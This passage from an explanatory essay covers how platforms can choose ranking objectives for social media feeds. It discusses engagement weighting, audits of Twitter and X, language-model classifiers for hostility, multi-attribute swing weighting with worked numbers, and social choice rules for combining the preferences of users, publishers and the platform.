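Value-faithfulness is how much more likely a user is to show the behaviour towards the better of two items. Noise is the error in the platform's predictions of the behaviour, which tends to be larger for rare behaviours because the system has fewer examples to learn from. Robustness is how hard it is for creators to provoke the behaviour without improving the item. Creators can easily get clicks with a misleading headline, so clicks have low robustness.

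The best weights for users follow a short formula:

weight of a behaviour ∝ value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction error

Suppose an app has a "worth my time" button with a faithfulness of 0.06 and a variance of 0.003, while a like has a faithfulness of 0.03 and a variance of 0.0005. The formula gives 20 for the button and 60 for the like. The button is twice as faithful, but the like should get three times the weight because the app can predict it much better. This helps explain why platforms that collect good survey answers still rely on engagement.

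Robustness does not appear in the formula because the underlying model has two creators who compete for one user and find manipulation equally hard. Both therefore manipulate equally, and their efforts cancel out. The user sees the same ranking as before, but the creators have wasted their effort, so they would prefer more weight on behaviours that are hard to manipulate. The best weights for users and for creators can therefore differ widely even when everyone agrees about which items are good. If one creator could manipulate more easily, the efforts would no longer cancel out. A site that specialises in misleading headlines, for example, probably produces them more easily than a local newspaper does, and then robustness would matter to users too.

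Milli and colleagues tested the formula on links that people shared on Facebook in 2017. They took the "love" reaction as a sign of true value and measured the faithfulness of the other reactions by their correlation with it. Weights from the formula produced more user value than either weights based on faithfulness alone or Facebook's own weights, which counted every emoji reaction as five likes. This result is partly circular, because "love" both defined user value and helped to set the weights. The formula's top links also contained less misinformation and came from better-quality sites. These results are more impressive, because neither misinformation nor site quality was used to set the weights.

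### How the choice of measure changes the feed

The strongest evidence that the measure matters comes from an audit of Twitter, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *PNAS Nexus*). The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023 and collected two sets of tweets for each person: the first ten in the engagement-based timeline and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. They judged the author's emotions and their own, whether political tweets attacked the other side, and whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one when they used Twitter. Some people took part up to four times, and the participants completed 1,730 surveys in total (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023 preprint).

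The table shows how the engagement timeline differed from the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much the chronological timelines varied from person to person.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
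| Readers' wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Engagement ranking did slightly better than chronological order at finding tweets that people wanted, but for political tweets it did worse.

The researchers then built a third timeline from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more like it, and kept the ten with the highest scores. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement timeline, and contained less political hostility.

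Almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on readers' own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and readers saw fewer posts by political opponents. Ranking by stated preference therefore served the users' objective better than the public's. Readers' feelings about the two sides also did not differ significantly between the stated-preference and engagement timelines.

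With only three possible scores, many tweets tied, and the researchers had broken the ties at random. When they instead ranked hostile tweets last within each tie, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more from their own side.

These alternative timelines were simulated from only about twenty tweets per person, around half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, whereas a platform could choose from many more. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Still, the comparison is realistic because many platforms already predict survey answers and use them in ranking.

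A newer study suggests that the kind of engagement matters too. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. Their answers had an average correlation of 0.30, on a scale from −1 to 1, with the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed, but a correlation of −0.15 with the values that X's ranking promoted.

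Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies were almost uncorrelated with those values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply to argue. When Epstein and colleagues collected the feeds in autumn 2024, the latest published weights dated from 2023 and strongly favoured replies. The engagement results come from only 149 people, and the study does not prove that replies caused the mismatch. It still casts doubt on the 0.93 that the latent-variable model assigned to a reply, although that model was applied to notifications and used a different definition of value.

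### Turning a social-science scale into a classifier

If users' own choices don't reduce attacks on the other side, a designer who wants to reduce hostility has to measure it directly. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) builds on the precise questionnaires that political scientists have spent years writing about things like hostility. A societal objective function turns one of these questionnaires into a score for posts.

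The researchers chose a scale of anti-democratic attitudes with eight parts, including dislike of the other party, support for partisan violence and distrust of people in general. Two of them wrote rules for rating a post from 1 to 3 on each part. For dislike of the other party, they looked for partisan name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration. A post with neither scored 1, one with either scored 2, and one with both scored 3. The eight ratings add up to between 8 and 24, and the feed moves posts with high totals down.

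Two researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts by hand, then gave the same rules to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time. They adjusted the instructions using 205 of the posts and tested GPT-4 on the other 200. Its totals had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human totals and were off by 1.2 points on average. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.78 between GPT-4 and the human ratings, compared with 0.895 between the two researchers.

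The separate parts of the scale did not all do so well:

| Part of the scale | Agreement (alpha) | Correct ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of the other party | 0.81 | 90.5% |
| Support for partisan violence | 0.73 | 90.0% |
| Biased view of political facts | 0.51 | 56.0% |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 0.32 | 97.5% |
| Support for undemocratic practices | −0.09 | 72.5% |

GPT-4 rated 97.5% of posts correctly on support for undemocratic candidates, yet agreement was low. The researchers had given 99% of the test posts the lowest rating, 1, on this part, so a program that always answered 1 would have been right 99% of the time. Only about two of the 200 posts could test whether GPT-4 recognised such support. Because these posts were rare, the errors barely affected the total. A platform mainly concerned with calls to overturn an election should collect many more examples before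 it trusts the score.

The original questionnaire measures what a person believes, whereas the classifier's ratings are judgements about what a post would encourage its readers to believe. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, ranking high-scoring posts lower reduced dislike of the other party compared with engagement ranking, but not compared with chronological order.

Other researchers have extended the approach to more values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system in which a language model scores posts on the same 19 basic values, so users can reorder their feeds by the values they choose.

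However, people often disagree about which values a post expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) collected 32,370 ratings of 5,211 posts from 1,079 Americans. Everyone who rated a post about invisible disabilities saw concern for others in it and nobody saw tradition, but they were split on humility. Overall, agreement between people was low, and agreement between a standard language model and people was even lower. Jia's two raters agreed much more, probably because they had written the rules together, so their agreement does not show that the public would read the posts the same way.

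Epstein and colleagues respond by adapting the classifier to each person, using a few posts that person has rated. The adapted classifier's predictions matched a person's ratings better than other people's ratings did, with a rank correlation 66% higher. This works well for someone adjusting their own feed, but it helps less with a public objective such as reducing hostility, because the platform still has to decide whose idea of hostility counts.

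### Checking a measure before use

A measure should agree with an independent measure of the same thing. To check the latent-variable model, researchers could survey a new sample of users about notifications and compare their answers with the model's probabilities. The Twitter audit included such a check. GPT-4 answered the same questions about the tweets as the readers did, and its answers showed the same overall pattern. Interviews also help. Milli and colleagues considered but rejected likes as their anchor because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

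Agreement has to hold for each group and language, because an average can hide poor agreement for a minority. Some early hate-speech classifiers labelled tweets in African American English as offensive more often than other tweets. Jia's classifier was tuned on American political posts and Epstein's on posts in English, so neither result shows that the method would work in Nigeria or Brazil. A platform operating there would need local speakers to rate a sample of posts, and should report agreement separately for each language.

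The measure should also change when the outcome changes. The audit paper cites an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. A lower hostility score for a feed therefore doesn't prove that its readers have become less hostile. A platform can test this by showing randomly chosen groups different amounts of hostile content for several weeks and then asking how they feel about their political opponents. If the score falls but these feelings stay the same, the score measures only the tone of the feed, and the platform still needs a measure for the public's objective. The platform would need to repeat the test periodically because creators adapt to whatever the ranking rewards.

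## Asking each group what it would trade for what

Even if a news app's operators can measure readers' satisfaction, small publishers' exposure, hostility and advertising revenue, they still have to decide how much to give up on one to improve another. Governments and utilities face similar choices when they plan power supplies or decide how much water to release from a dam. Some use multi-attribute value analysis, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 book. Each group states its trade-offs as numbers, and a formula uses them to score every option.

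Danielson (2009), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Complex Public Decisions*, contrasts multi-attribute analysis with cost-benefit analysis, which converts every effect into money. People rarely agree on a price for cultural heritage or public trust, so analysts often leave these effects out. Multi-attribute analysis keeps each effect in its own units until people have said how much it matters to them.

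### From objectives to a score

Analysts start by asking people what they care about. Gregory (2002), in *Incorporating Value Trade-offs into Community-Based Environmental Risk Decisions*, recommends separating ends, which people value for their own sake, from means, which they value only for what they lead to. "Fewer posts from anonymous accounts" is probably a means to "less hostility", so counting both would count the same benefit twice.

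The analysts then choose a measure for each end, put together a set of options and predict how each option would perform. Suppose the news app has four candidate ranking policies, of which P1 is its present feed:

| Measure | Range, worst to best | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions that users rate worthwhile | 60% to 70% | 60% | 68% | 64% | 70% |
| Small publishers' share of exposure | 10% to 30% | 10% | 15% | 30% | 12% |
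| Change in advertising revenue | −4% to 0% | 0% | −1% | −2% | −4% |
| Hostile posts per 100 shown | 8 to 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

All four policies are Pareto-optimal, so the app cannot discard any of them without a judgement about what matters more.

A value function converts each measure into a score from 0, for the worst level in the range, to 1, for the best. The simplest one is a straight line. P2's 68% lies eight tenths of the way from 60% to 70%, so it scores 0.8. To find out whether a curve would fit better, an analyst can use bisection, which means asking for the level that splits the range into two equally valuable parts. If a publisher considers a rise from 10% to 16% of exposure as good as a rise from 16% to 30%, then 16% scores 0.5. A smooth curve through that point would give P2 about 0.43 for exposure, whereas a straight line gives it 0.25. The rest of this example uses straight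 lines:

| Policy | Worthwhile sessions | Exposure | Revenue | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| P2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| P3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| P4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

To find the swing weights, the analyst next asks people to imagine a feed at the worst level on every measure and to pick the one measure they would most like to move to its best level. That swing gets 100 points, and people rate the other swings against it. Suppose the users' representatives give 100 points to raising worthwhile sessions from 60% to 70%, 60 to cutting hostile posts from 8 to 3, and 20 to each of the other two swings. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1.

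The overall value of a policy is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its weight:

V = Σ (weight of the measure × value score on the measure)

For users, P2 is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.62. The next table gives invented weights for three groups and the resulting totals.

| Group | Weight: worthwhile | Weight: exposure | Weight: revenue | Weight: hostility | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
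|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.47 | **0.81** |
| Publishers | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.42 | **0.78** | 0.26 |
| Platform | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.70 | **0.72** | 0.50 | 0.26 |

Users prefer P4, publishers prefer P3, and the platform prefers P2, though only narrowly over the present feed. The totals do not show how much one group's gain should count against another's loss, so choosing among the policies is a separate problem.

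The weights also imply exchange rates, which people can check against their own judgement. For users, one point of worthwhile sessions is worth 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.05, and one fewer hostile post per 100 is worth 0.3 ÷ 5 = 0.06. They should therefore be willing to give up 1.2 points of worthwhile sessions to remove one hostile post per 100. If that sounds wrong to them, they should change their weights.

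The platform would give up one point of revenue only for at least 8.75 points of worthwhile sessions. P2 gains eight for each point of revenue lost, so it ranks above P1 only because the managers also gave small weights to exposure and hostility. Without those weights, they would keep the present feed.

Members of a group may also disagree. *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* (Parnell and Trainor, 2009) describes a way to arrive at one set of weights. Each member divides 100 points among the measures, and those with unusual answers explain them. The group votes again until it agrees on how to rank the measures. Members then choose weights that follow this ranking, and the analyst averages them. If disagreements remain, the analyst records them and tests whether they would change the preferred option. These disagreements often do not change it.

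### Why a weight needs a range

People readily answer questions such as "How important is revenue compared with users' satisfaction?" Parnell and Trainor call this question inadequately defined, because the answer depends on how much of each is at stake. A manager may care more about revenue in general and still prefer a ten-point rise in satisfaction to a 0.1% rise in revenue.

Suppose the news app adds a fifth policy, under which users would rate only 50% of sessions worthwhile. The range for that measure now runs from 50% to 70%, so P1's score on it rises from 0 to 0.5 and P2's from 0.8 to 0.9. If the managers keep their old weights, P1 overtakes P2 by 0.80 to 0.74, although neither policy has changed. Because the swing in worthwhile sessions is now twice as large, the managers should give that measure twice as many points. P2 then leads again, by 0.76 to 0.75.

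Parnell and Trainor, who taught at the US Military Academy, noticed that students said they understood swing weights, which depend on both a measure's importance and its range, and then went back to rating importance alone. Their remedy is a grid with importance along the top and the size of the range down the side. A measure that is very important and varies a lot must get more weight than any measure elsewhere in the grid. The US Army used such a grid to assess about 100 bases for a round of closures in 2005. Three experienced analysts needed several hours just to define the rows and columns.

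### When the scores can be added

Adding the scores is valid only if the objectives are preferentially independent, meaning that how much people would give up on one objective to gain on another does not depend on the levels of the rest. An analyst can test this by asking the same trade-off question at two levels of a third objective. If three posts per 100 are hostile, a user might give up two points of worthwhile sessions to raise small publishers' exposure from 10% to 20%. If eight are hostile, she might give up nothing, because she expects the extra articles to attract more abuse. No single set of weights can represent both answers. The analyst could redefine the exposure objective, for example by counting only articles that do not lead to abuse, or use a formula in which objectives interact.

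People can also object that a sum allows an excellent result on one objective to make up for a terrible result on another. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, met this objection when they asked people at a German university about its future energy supply. Most of them rejected what the additive formula implied about hypothetical options. The researchers therefore used a weighted power mean:

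V = (Σ weight × score^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, this is the ordinary weighted sum. As γ falls towards 0, a low score on any objective pulls the total down further. Bergup and colleagues set γ to 0.2 and checked how other values affected their results.

In the feed example, setting γ to 0.2 changes the outcome so that users and the platform both prefer P2. P4's total for users falls from 0.81 to 0.48, mainly because it scores 0 on revenue, while P2's falls only from 0.62 to 0.58. But P4 scores 0 because its 4% fall in revenue is the worst result among the four policies, and a fall of that size may be tolerable. When a formula penalises low scores heavily, the result depends on where the analyst set the bottom of each range.

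### When people refuse to trade

Some people refuse to say how much of one thing they would accept in exchange for another. Gregory draws on research into "protected values", which people regard as absolute, and "taboo trade-offs", which they find offensive even to consider, such as exchanging children's health for money. But people also refuse because they lack information or think elected officials should decide.

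An analyst therefore needs to find out why people refuse to make trade-offs. Around Tillamook Bay in Oregon, many residents at first refused to discuss trade-offs between options for cleaning up the estuary. Gregory's team gave them a workbook that set out each plan's advantages and disadvantages, and suggested ways to compensate those who would lose out. Most then took part. Several explained that they had objected to a process that ignored their concerns, not to trade-offs themselves.

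A better measure sometimes helps. When officials in Washington state compared sites for hazardous waste, an Indian Nation agreed to use the distance from any known sacred site as one measure of the effect on its culture. Everyone involved preferred this measure to none, although nobody thought it captured cultural identity.

If a group still refuses, the analyst can turn its demand into a limit that every option must meet, and ask for trade-offs only among the remaining options. A limit of six hostile posts per 100 would remove P1 from the feed example. A limit of three would leave only P4, so nobody's weights would matter. People should see which options a limit removes before they insist on it.

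Leaving a weight blank is risky because it can be mistaken for indifference. One person in Bergup and colleagues' study declined to weight the environmental objectives, explaining that long professional experience made it hard to generalise from the chosen measures. The results group this person in a cluster with someone who gave the environment a low weight. It would be safer to calculate the ranking with several assumed weights and report how much it changes.

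### The Analytic Hierarchy Process

The Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, is a popular alternative to swing weighting. People compare two objectives at a time and rate how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equal) to 9.

Suppose a user rates worthwhile sessions as twice as important as low hostility, and low hostility as three times as important as small publishers' exposure. To be consistent, she should rate worthwhile sessions as six times as important as exposure, but she rates them as only three times as important. The AHP puts her ratings in a matrix and uses its principal eigenvector to find the weights that best fit all her answers. These are 0.53 for worthwhile sessions, 0.33 for low hostility and 0.14 for exposure. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is 3.05, and it would be exactly 3 if her answers were consistent. That gives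 a consistency ratio of about 0.05, below Saaty's recommended limit of 0.10, so the analyst would accept her answers.

This check is the AHP's main advantage. Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney (2020), in *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility*, chose the method because they expected it to give more reliable weights than asking people for scores directly. Their example is a hypothetical lender balancing profit against two definitions of fairness between younger and older applicants. People would first see graphs of how the three objectives conflict, and then compare the objectives in pairs.

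AHP comparisons typically leave out the ranges, which makes it less clear what the weights mean (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018, *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*). The user in the example might have been thinking of a ten-point or a one-point rise in worthwhile sessions. Swing weighting was designed to avoid this problem.

The 1-to-9 scale also limits how strongly people can favour one objective. Someone who rates one of four objectives 9 against each of the others gives it a weight of 9 ÷ (9 + 3) = 0.75. With ten objectives the maximum is 9 ÷ (9 + 9) = 0.5, which would be too low for the platform's managers in the feed example, who gave revenue a weight of 0.7.

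An analyst can avoid the first problem by asking people to compare swings in pairs: "How much more would you value going from 60% to 70% than going from eight hostile posts to three?" This keeps the consistency check and gives the weights a clear meaning. In a feed, the ranges may change with every round of new policies, so they matter more than the choice between the two methods.

### Energy and water planning

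Two West German projects in the 1980s tested whether ordinary people could state their trade-offs on an issue as contentious as nuclear power. Renn's *Decision Analytic Tools for Resolving Uncertainty in the Energy Debate*, written for the Nuclear Research Centre in Jülich, describes a study that combined the concerns of nine interest groups in one "value tree", a branching list of objectives. Experts scored the energy options, and randomly chosen citizens supplied the weights after a four-day seminar. The citizens met in 24 groups across the country to judge four energy scenarios. Most openly favoured the moderate ones, but for more than 40% of them, a simplified multi-attribute model scored the most anti-nuclear scenario highest.

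*Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* (Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel, 1990) describes two "public value forums", which combined group discussion with formal questions about trade-offs, for selected members of the West German public. The participants were comfortable with the procedure, but the options they preferred intuitively often differed from those that best fitted their stated values. They were eager to resolve these inconsistencies, and moved towards more moderate options as they did so.

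When the model's answer conflicts with a person's intuitive one, either may be wrong. The model may include an objective the person had overlooked, or leave out one the person had considered intuitively. Asking people to reconsider both answers is therefore useful, but it takes a lot of time. Keeney and colleagues concluded that the forums were too expensive for large representative samples and would mainly suit small groups of opinion leaders and stakeholders' representatives.

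British Columbia used a similar approach on a much larger scale, but usually without the weights. According to the Government of British Columbia's *Water use planning*, committees of public agencies, First Nations, local interests and members of the public reviewed how each of 23 facilities belonging to BC Hydro, the province's public electricity company, used its water.

BC Hydro's *Stave River Water Use Plan* (1999) records one of these reviews. The committee agreed on eight objectives, including cheap electricity, healthy fish populations, recreation and the protection of First Nations heritage sites. It drew up twelve ways of running the dams, had their effects estimated, and combined the best parts into two final options. One kept the reservoir's level steadier, which might help fish, and the other stayed closer to existing practice, with changes to benefit heritage sites and recreation.

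Scientists could not tell the committee how much a steadier level would help, so the members agreed on the second plan and added monitoring to find out, with an interim review after five years and a full one after ten. Eighty percent endorsed the package and 20% accepted it, meaning that it met their minimum needs though they might have preferred something else. The plan was expected to improve on existing operations for every objective, including a gain of about $120,000 a year after monitoring costs. BC Hydro later lowered the bottom of its estimate, which would reduce that gain to about $50,000. Gregory recounts that a 20-member committee on the nearby Alouette River also reached a consensus after starting in sharp disagreement.

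These committees compared predicted effects and negotiated. At the Bridge River, another of the province's hydroelectric sites, the analysts chose not to use a formula for overall value because they considered it "unwieldy and insufficiently transparent" for a process with many stakeholders (Failing, Horn and Higgins, 2004, *Using Expert Judgment and Stakeholder Values to Evaluate Adaptive Management Options*). By contrast, *Value-Focused Thinking about Strategic Decisions at BC Hydro* reports that analysts built such a formula for the company's own strategy, using objectives from only three people, and that it guided senior planners. A clear table of consequences may be enough for negotiating over a few options, but weights become more useful when there are too many options to discuss one by one.

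That was the situation at Ruhr University Bochum, which uses about as much energy as 12,000 German households and plans to eliminate its emissions by 2045. Bergup and colleagues interviewed 16 people, including managers, students, staff, energy suppliers and a climate campaigner, about their objectives. The researchers defined 11 measures, from running costs to the number of lorries crossing the campus. Twelve of the interviewees returned to give their preferences, two of them jointly, which made 11 sets of answers. The researchers used swing weighting to set the weights and bisection to estimate the most important value functions. Most of these functions showed that people cared more about improvements when performance was poor.

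A computer model generated the options, 691 in all. It found the cheapest energy system that met the university's needs, then searched for systems that cost up to 30% more and differed on the measures people had named. No option was in every participant's top 10%, and the cheapest was in the top 10% for only three of the 11 participants.

The results still showed where people agreed. Every system in anyone's top 10% used a deep geothermal plant and waste heat from the university's data centre at full capacity. People disagreed about whether to supply the remaining heat with electricity or by burning biomass. A platform could similarly look for a change to the ranking that appears in every group's best policies, even though the groups disagree about the rest.

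### Biases in the weights

How an analyst arranges the questions affects the answers. Most of the evidence for this comes from experiments in which students made hypothetical decisions, so Marttunen and colleagues looked for the same effects in 61 real environmental and energy cases.

The best-documented effect is the splitting bias. If an analyst replaces "hostile posts" with "insults" and "threats", people tend to give the two parts more weight together than they gave the whole. This has happened even when researchers warned people about it. Whoever lists the objectives can therefore give a concern more weight by splitting it. Asking people to weight the main objectives before they see the subdivisions may reduce this effect, but it can introduce an asymmetry bias. When people then divide each main objective's weight among its parts, the parts of an objective with few subdivisions tend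 to get more weight than the parts of one with many. The 61 cases showed signs of this bias.

The cases did not support the idea that individuals spread weights equally over all objectives. But earlier experiments found that, averaged over a large group, an objective's weight tends towards 1/n, where n is the number of objectives. A platform that averaged thousands of users' answers about four objectives might get a weight near 0.25 for each, mostly because it had listed four objectives.

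Range insensitivity, the mistake that put P1 ahead of P2 above, is also common in experiments. Showing people the ranges reduces it. People also tend to give too much weight to proxies. In one experiment, participants gave more weight to the level of air pollution than their concern about the illness it caused justified. Users may likewise overrate a fall in hostile posts if they really want people to treat each other better.

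Deliberate exaggeration is harder to detect. A publishers' association that expects a negotiation has a reason to put all its points on exposure. Asking about specific trades can reveal this, because few publishers who share in the platform's revenue would accept a 4% fall in that revenue for a 0.1-point rise in their exposure.

Analysts can check for the other biases by randomly splitting a group in half and giving each half a different list of objectives or different ranges. If the implied exchange rates differ widely between the halves, the platform should treat the weights as rough estimates.

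### From a dam to a feed

No published study appears to have carried out the full procedure, from objectives to value functions, swing weights and totals, with a large platform's real stakeholders. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar procedure for a machine-learning system, but their example uses an imaginary lender, and no real decision-makers supplied the weights.

The number of possible policies is probably the easiest difference to deal with. A committee can discuss a dozen ways of running a dam, but a ranking formula with fifteen adjustable weights has an unlimited number of versions. Once a group has given its value functions and weights, though, a single scoring formula can rate any policy whose effects someone can predict. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask people only about the objectives. Predicting the effects is difficult because a platform can test only some of the versions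 on real users.

Continual change causes more trouble. The Stave River plan was meant to last ten years before its full review, while X revised its published ranking weights within months. A group's values may be more stable, but its swing weights apply only to the ranges it was shown. Analysts can set each range by the best and worst options being considered, or by the best and worst possible outcomes. The wider ranges of possible outcomes would stay valid longer, but people would have to judge extremes that may never occur.

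The effects of a change are uncertain for both dams and feeds. At the Bridge River, biologists disagreed about whether releasing more water would help young salmon by giving them more space or harm them by making the river colder and faster. Failing and colleagues asked experts for probabilities and compared the expected benefits of trying different flows with the cost of the lost electricity. The committee then agreed on a programme of experimental releases.

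A platform can run experiments much more quickly and on randomly chosen users, but small prediction errors can still change the decision. In the feed example, P2 was predicted to reduce revenue by 1%, and the managers would switch to P1 if the reduction were slightly more than 1.1%.

Most users of a platform, unlike many people affected by a river, do not belong to an organisation that can send someone to a committee, and there may be hundreds of millions of them. They also may not share one set of preferences. In Bochum, people with similar rankings came from different parts of the university, so a single set of weights for "students" or "managers" would have hidden much of the disagreement. A platform should look for clusters of similar answers before averaging those of "users" or "publishers".

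A survey could ask many thousands of people swing questions, but Gregory warns that respondents who get a short introduction and a list of boxes to tick give little thought to the balance between objectives. A representative panel would have more time to consider it. The platform could then ask a large sample of users about the two or three exchange rates that most affect the result, to see how far the panel's answers differ from theirs.

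## Choosing one policy when the groups disagree

In the news app example, users prefer P4, publishers prefer P3, and the platform narrowly prefers P2. The app needs an aggregation rule, which turns several groups' preferences into one choice. Social choice theory studies these rules, though people also use them without knowing the theory. In *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*, Jannach (2022) describes studies in which people choosing for a group sometimes followed similar rules.

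The next table applies three rules to the groups' totals:

| Policy | Users | Publishers | Platform | Sum | Lowest total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.000 | 0.10 | 0.014 |
| P2 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.72 | **1.758** | 0.42 | **0.187** |
| P3 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1.750 | **0.47** | 0.183 |
| P4 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1.325 | 0.26 | 0.054 |

P2 has the highest sum and the highest product, but P3's worst-off group does better than the worst-off group under any other policy. The app could also use pairwise majority, which compares policies two at a time and gives each group one vote. P2 wins again because users and the platform prefer it to P3, publishers and the platform prefer it to P4, and everyone prefers it to P1.

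### What each rule assumes

Adding the totals treats a gain of 0.1 as equally valuable whichever group receives it. Moving from P2 to P3 would raise the publishers' total by 0.36 and lower the users' and platform's totals by a combined 0.37, so P2 has the higher sum. But a total of 1 only means that every measure is at the best level in its range. Going from 0 to 1 might save a small publisher from closing but make only a slight difference to a reader.

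Choosing the policy with the highest minimum requires comparing levels across groups, here by assuming that users at 0.47 under P3 are better off than publishers at 0.42 under P2. The choice also depends only on the minimum, so this rule would allow large losses for two groups in exchange for a very slight gain for the third.

The product depends on proportional changes, so doubling one group's total makes up for halving another's. The totals can be in different units, but each needs a meaningful zero. In 1950, John Nash proposed that bargainers multiply their gains over what each would get without a deal. If the app keeps its present feed, P1, when talks fail, P2 is the only policy from which all three groups gain, because P3 and P4 leave the platform worse off than P1. This version of the rule favours whoever benefits from the present feed.

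Pairwise majority uses only each group's ranking of the policies, so nobody has to compare the groups' scores. But two groups with mild preferences can outvote a third with a strong one.

### Testing how fragile the choice is

P2's sum is less than 0.01 higher than P3's. P2 would lose that lead if publishers' totals were weighted just over 2% more than the others, or if it cut advertising revenue by slightly more than 1.03% instead of 1%, a difference smaller than the error in any revenue forecast.

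The choice also depends on the range used to score each objective. Suppose the analyst considers a fifth policy that would cut revenue by 8%, rejects it, but leaves it in the calculation. The revenue range is now −8% to 0%, which raises P2's revenue score from 0.75 to 0.875 and P3's from 0.5 to 0.75. If the analyst keeps the old weights, P3 wins with a total of 2.00 to P2's 1.88.

The analyst should instead double the points for revenue, to match its wider range, and rescale each group's weights to add up to 1. P3 still wins, by 2.04 to 2.00. Rescaling divides the differences between policies by 1.7 for the platform, 1.2 for publishers and 1.1 for users, so it shrinks them most for the group that cares most about revenue. The platform's preferences therefore count for less in the sum, even though no group's preferences have changed.

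| Rule | Original range | Wider range, old weights | Wider range, corrected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | P2 | P3 | P3 |
| Lowest total | P3 | P3 | P3 |
| Product | P2 | P3 | P3 |
| Pairwise majority | P2 | P2 | P2 |

A sensitivity test repeats this calculation with other plausible ranges, weights, forecasts and rules. Here it narrows the choice to P2 and P3, but the evidence cannot determine which is better. The groups could negotiate over those two policies, or the engineers could look for one in between.

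### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule based on rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem applies when two or more voters rank three or more options. The rule must turn every possible combination of their rankings into a consistent collective ranking, and satisfy three further conditions:

- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
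- The collective order of two options depends only on how the voters order those two.
- No single voter's preferences always decide the result.

Pairwise majority voting fails because its results can form a cycle. If publishers preferred P4 to P2, one majority would prefer P4 to P2, another P2 to P3, and a third P3 to P4, so no policy would beat all the others.

The Borda rule avoids such cycles. With four policies, each group gives three points to its favourite, two to its second choice, one to its third and none to its last. P2 wins with seven points, followed by P3 with five, P4 with four and P1 with two. But the Borda rule breaks the second condition, because adding or removing a policy can reverse the order of two others.

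The theorem covers every method that uses only rankings. It does not cover the sum or the lowest total, which also use the size of the scores and compare them between groups. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains even with numerical scores if they cannot be compared between people. The rejected fifth policy illustrates the difficulty of comparing scores, since it reversed the order of P2 and P3 in the sum.

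Two other cases fall outside the theorem. With only two options, a simple majority vote meets all the conditions. If the options lie on a single scale, such as from least to most exposure for small publishers, and every voter prefers options closer to their favourite point, majority voting avoids cycles. But it can produce cycles when an app's groups disagree about several things at once.

### Counting groups or people

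All the calculations so far give each group equal weight, so one company counts as much as all the app's users combined. If every person counted equally, P4 would win because users outnumber everyone else. In the sum, P4 overtakes P2 once the users' total gets about 3.3 times the weight of each other group's.

Counting by group also lets whoever defines the groups influence which policy is chosen. If the app treated local newspapers and specialist magazines as separate groups with the same preferences, P3 would win on the sum, 2.53 to 2.18.

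A system that seems to give each person equal weight may instead give more weight to those who use it most. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, describe how Spotify pooled subscription fees and divided them among artists by number of streams. Suppose two subscribers each pay $10, and one plays 900 tracks while the other plays 100. Ignoring Spotify's own share, the second subscriber's artists receive $2 of the $20, although that subscriber paid half of it.

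Some procedures let participants decide how their input is weighted. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) presents a method for choosing which public projects to fund. Citizens vote as individuals and also assess 30 proposals against shared values. Together, they decide how much weight to give the votes and the assessments. The algorithm assigns a virtual budget to every participant and every value, and produces a receipt for each budget showing which projects it supported.

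### WeBuildAI: models that vote for people

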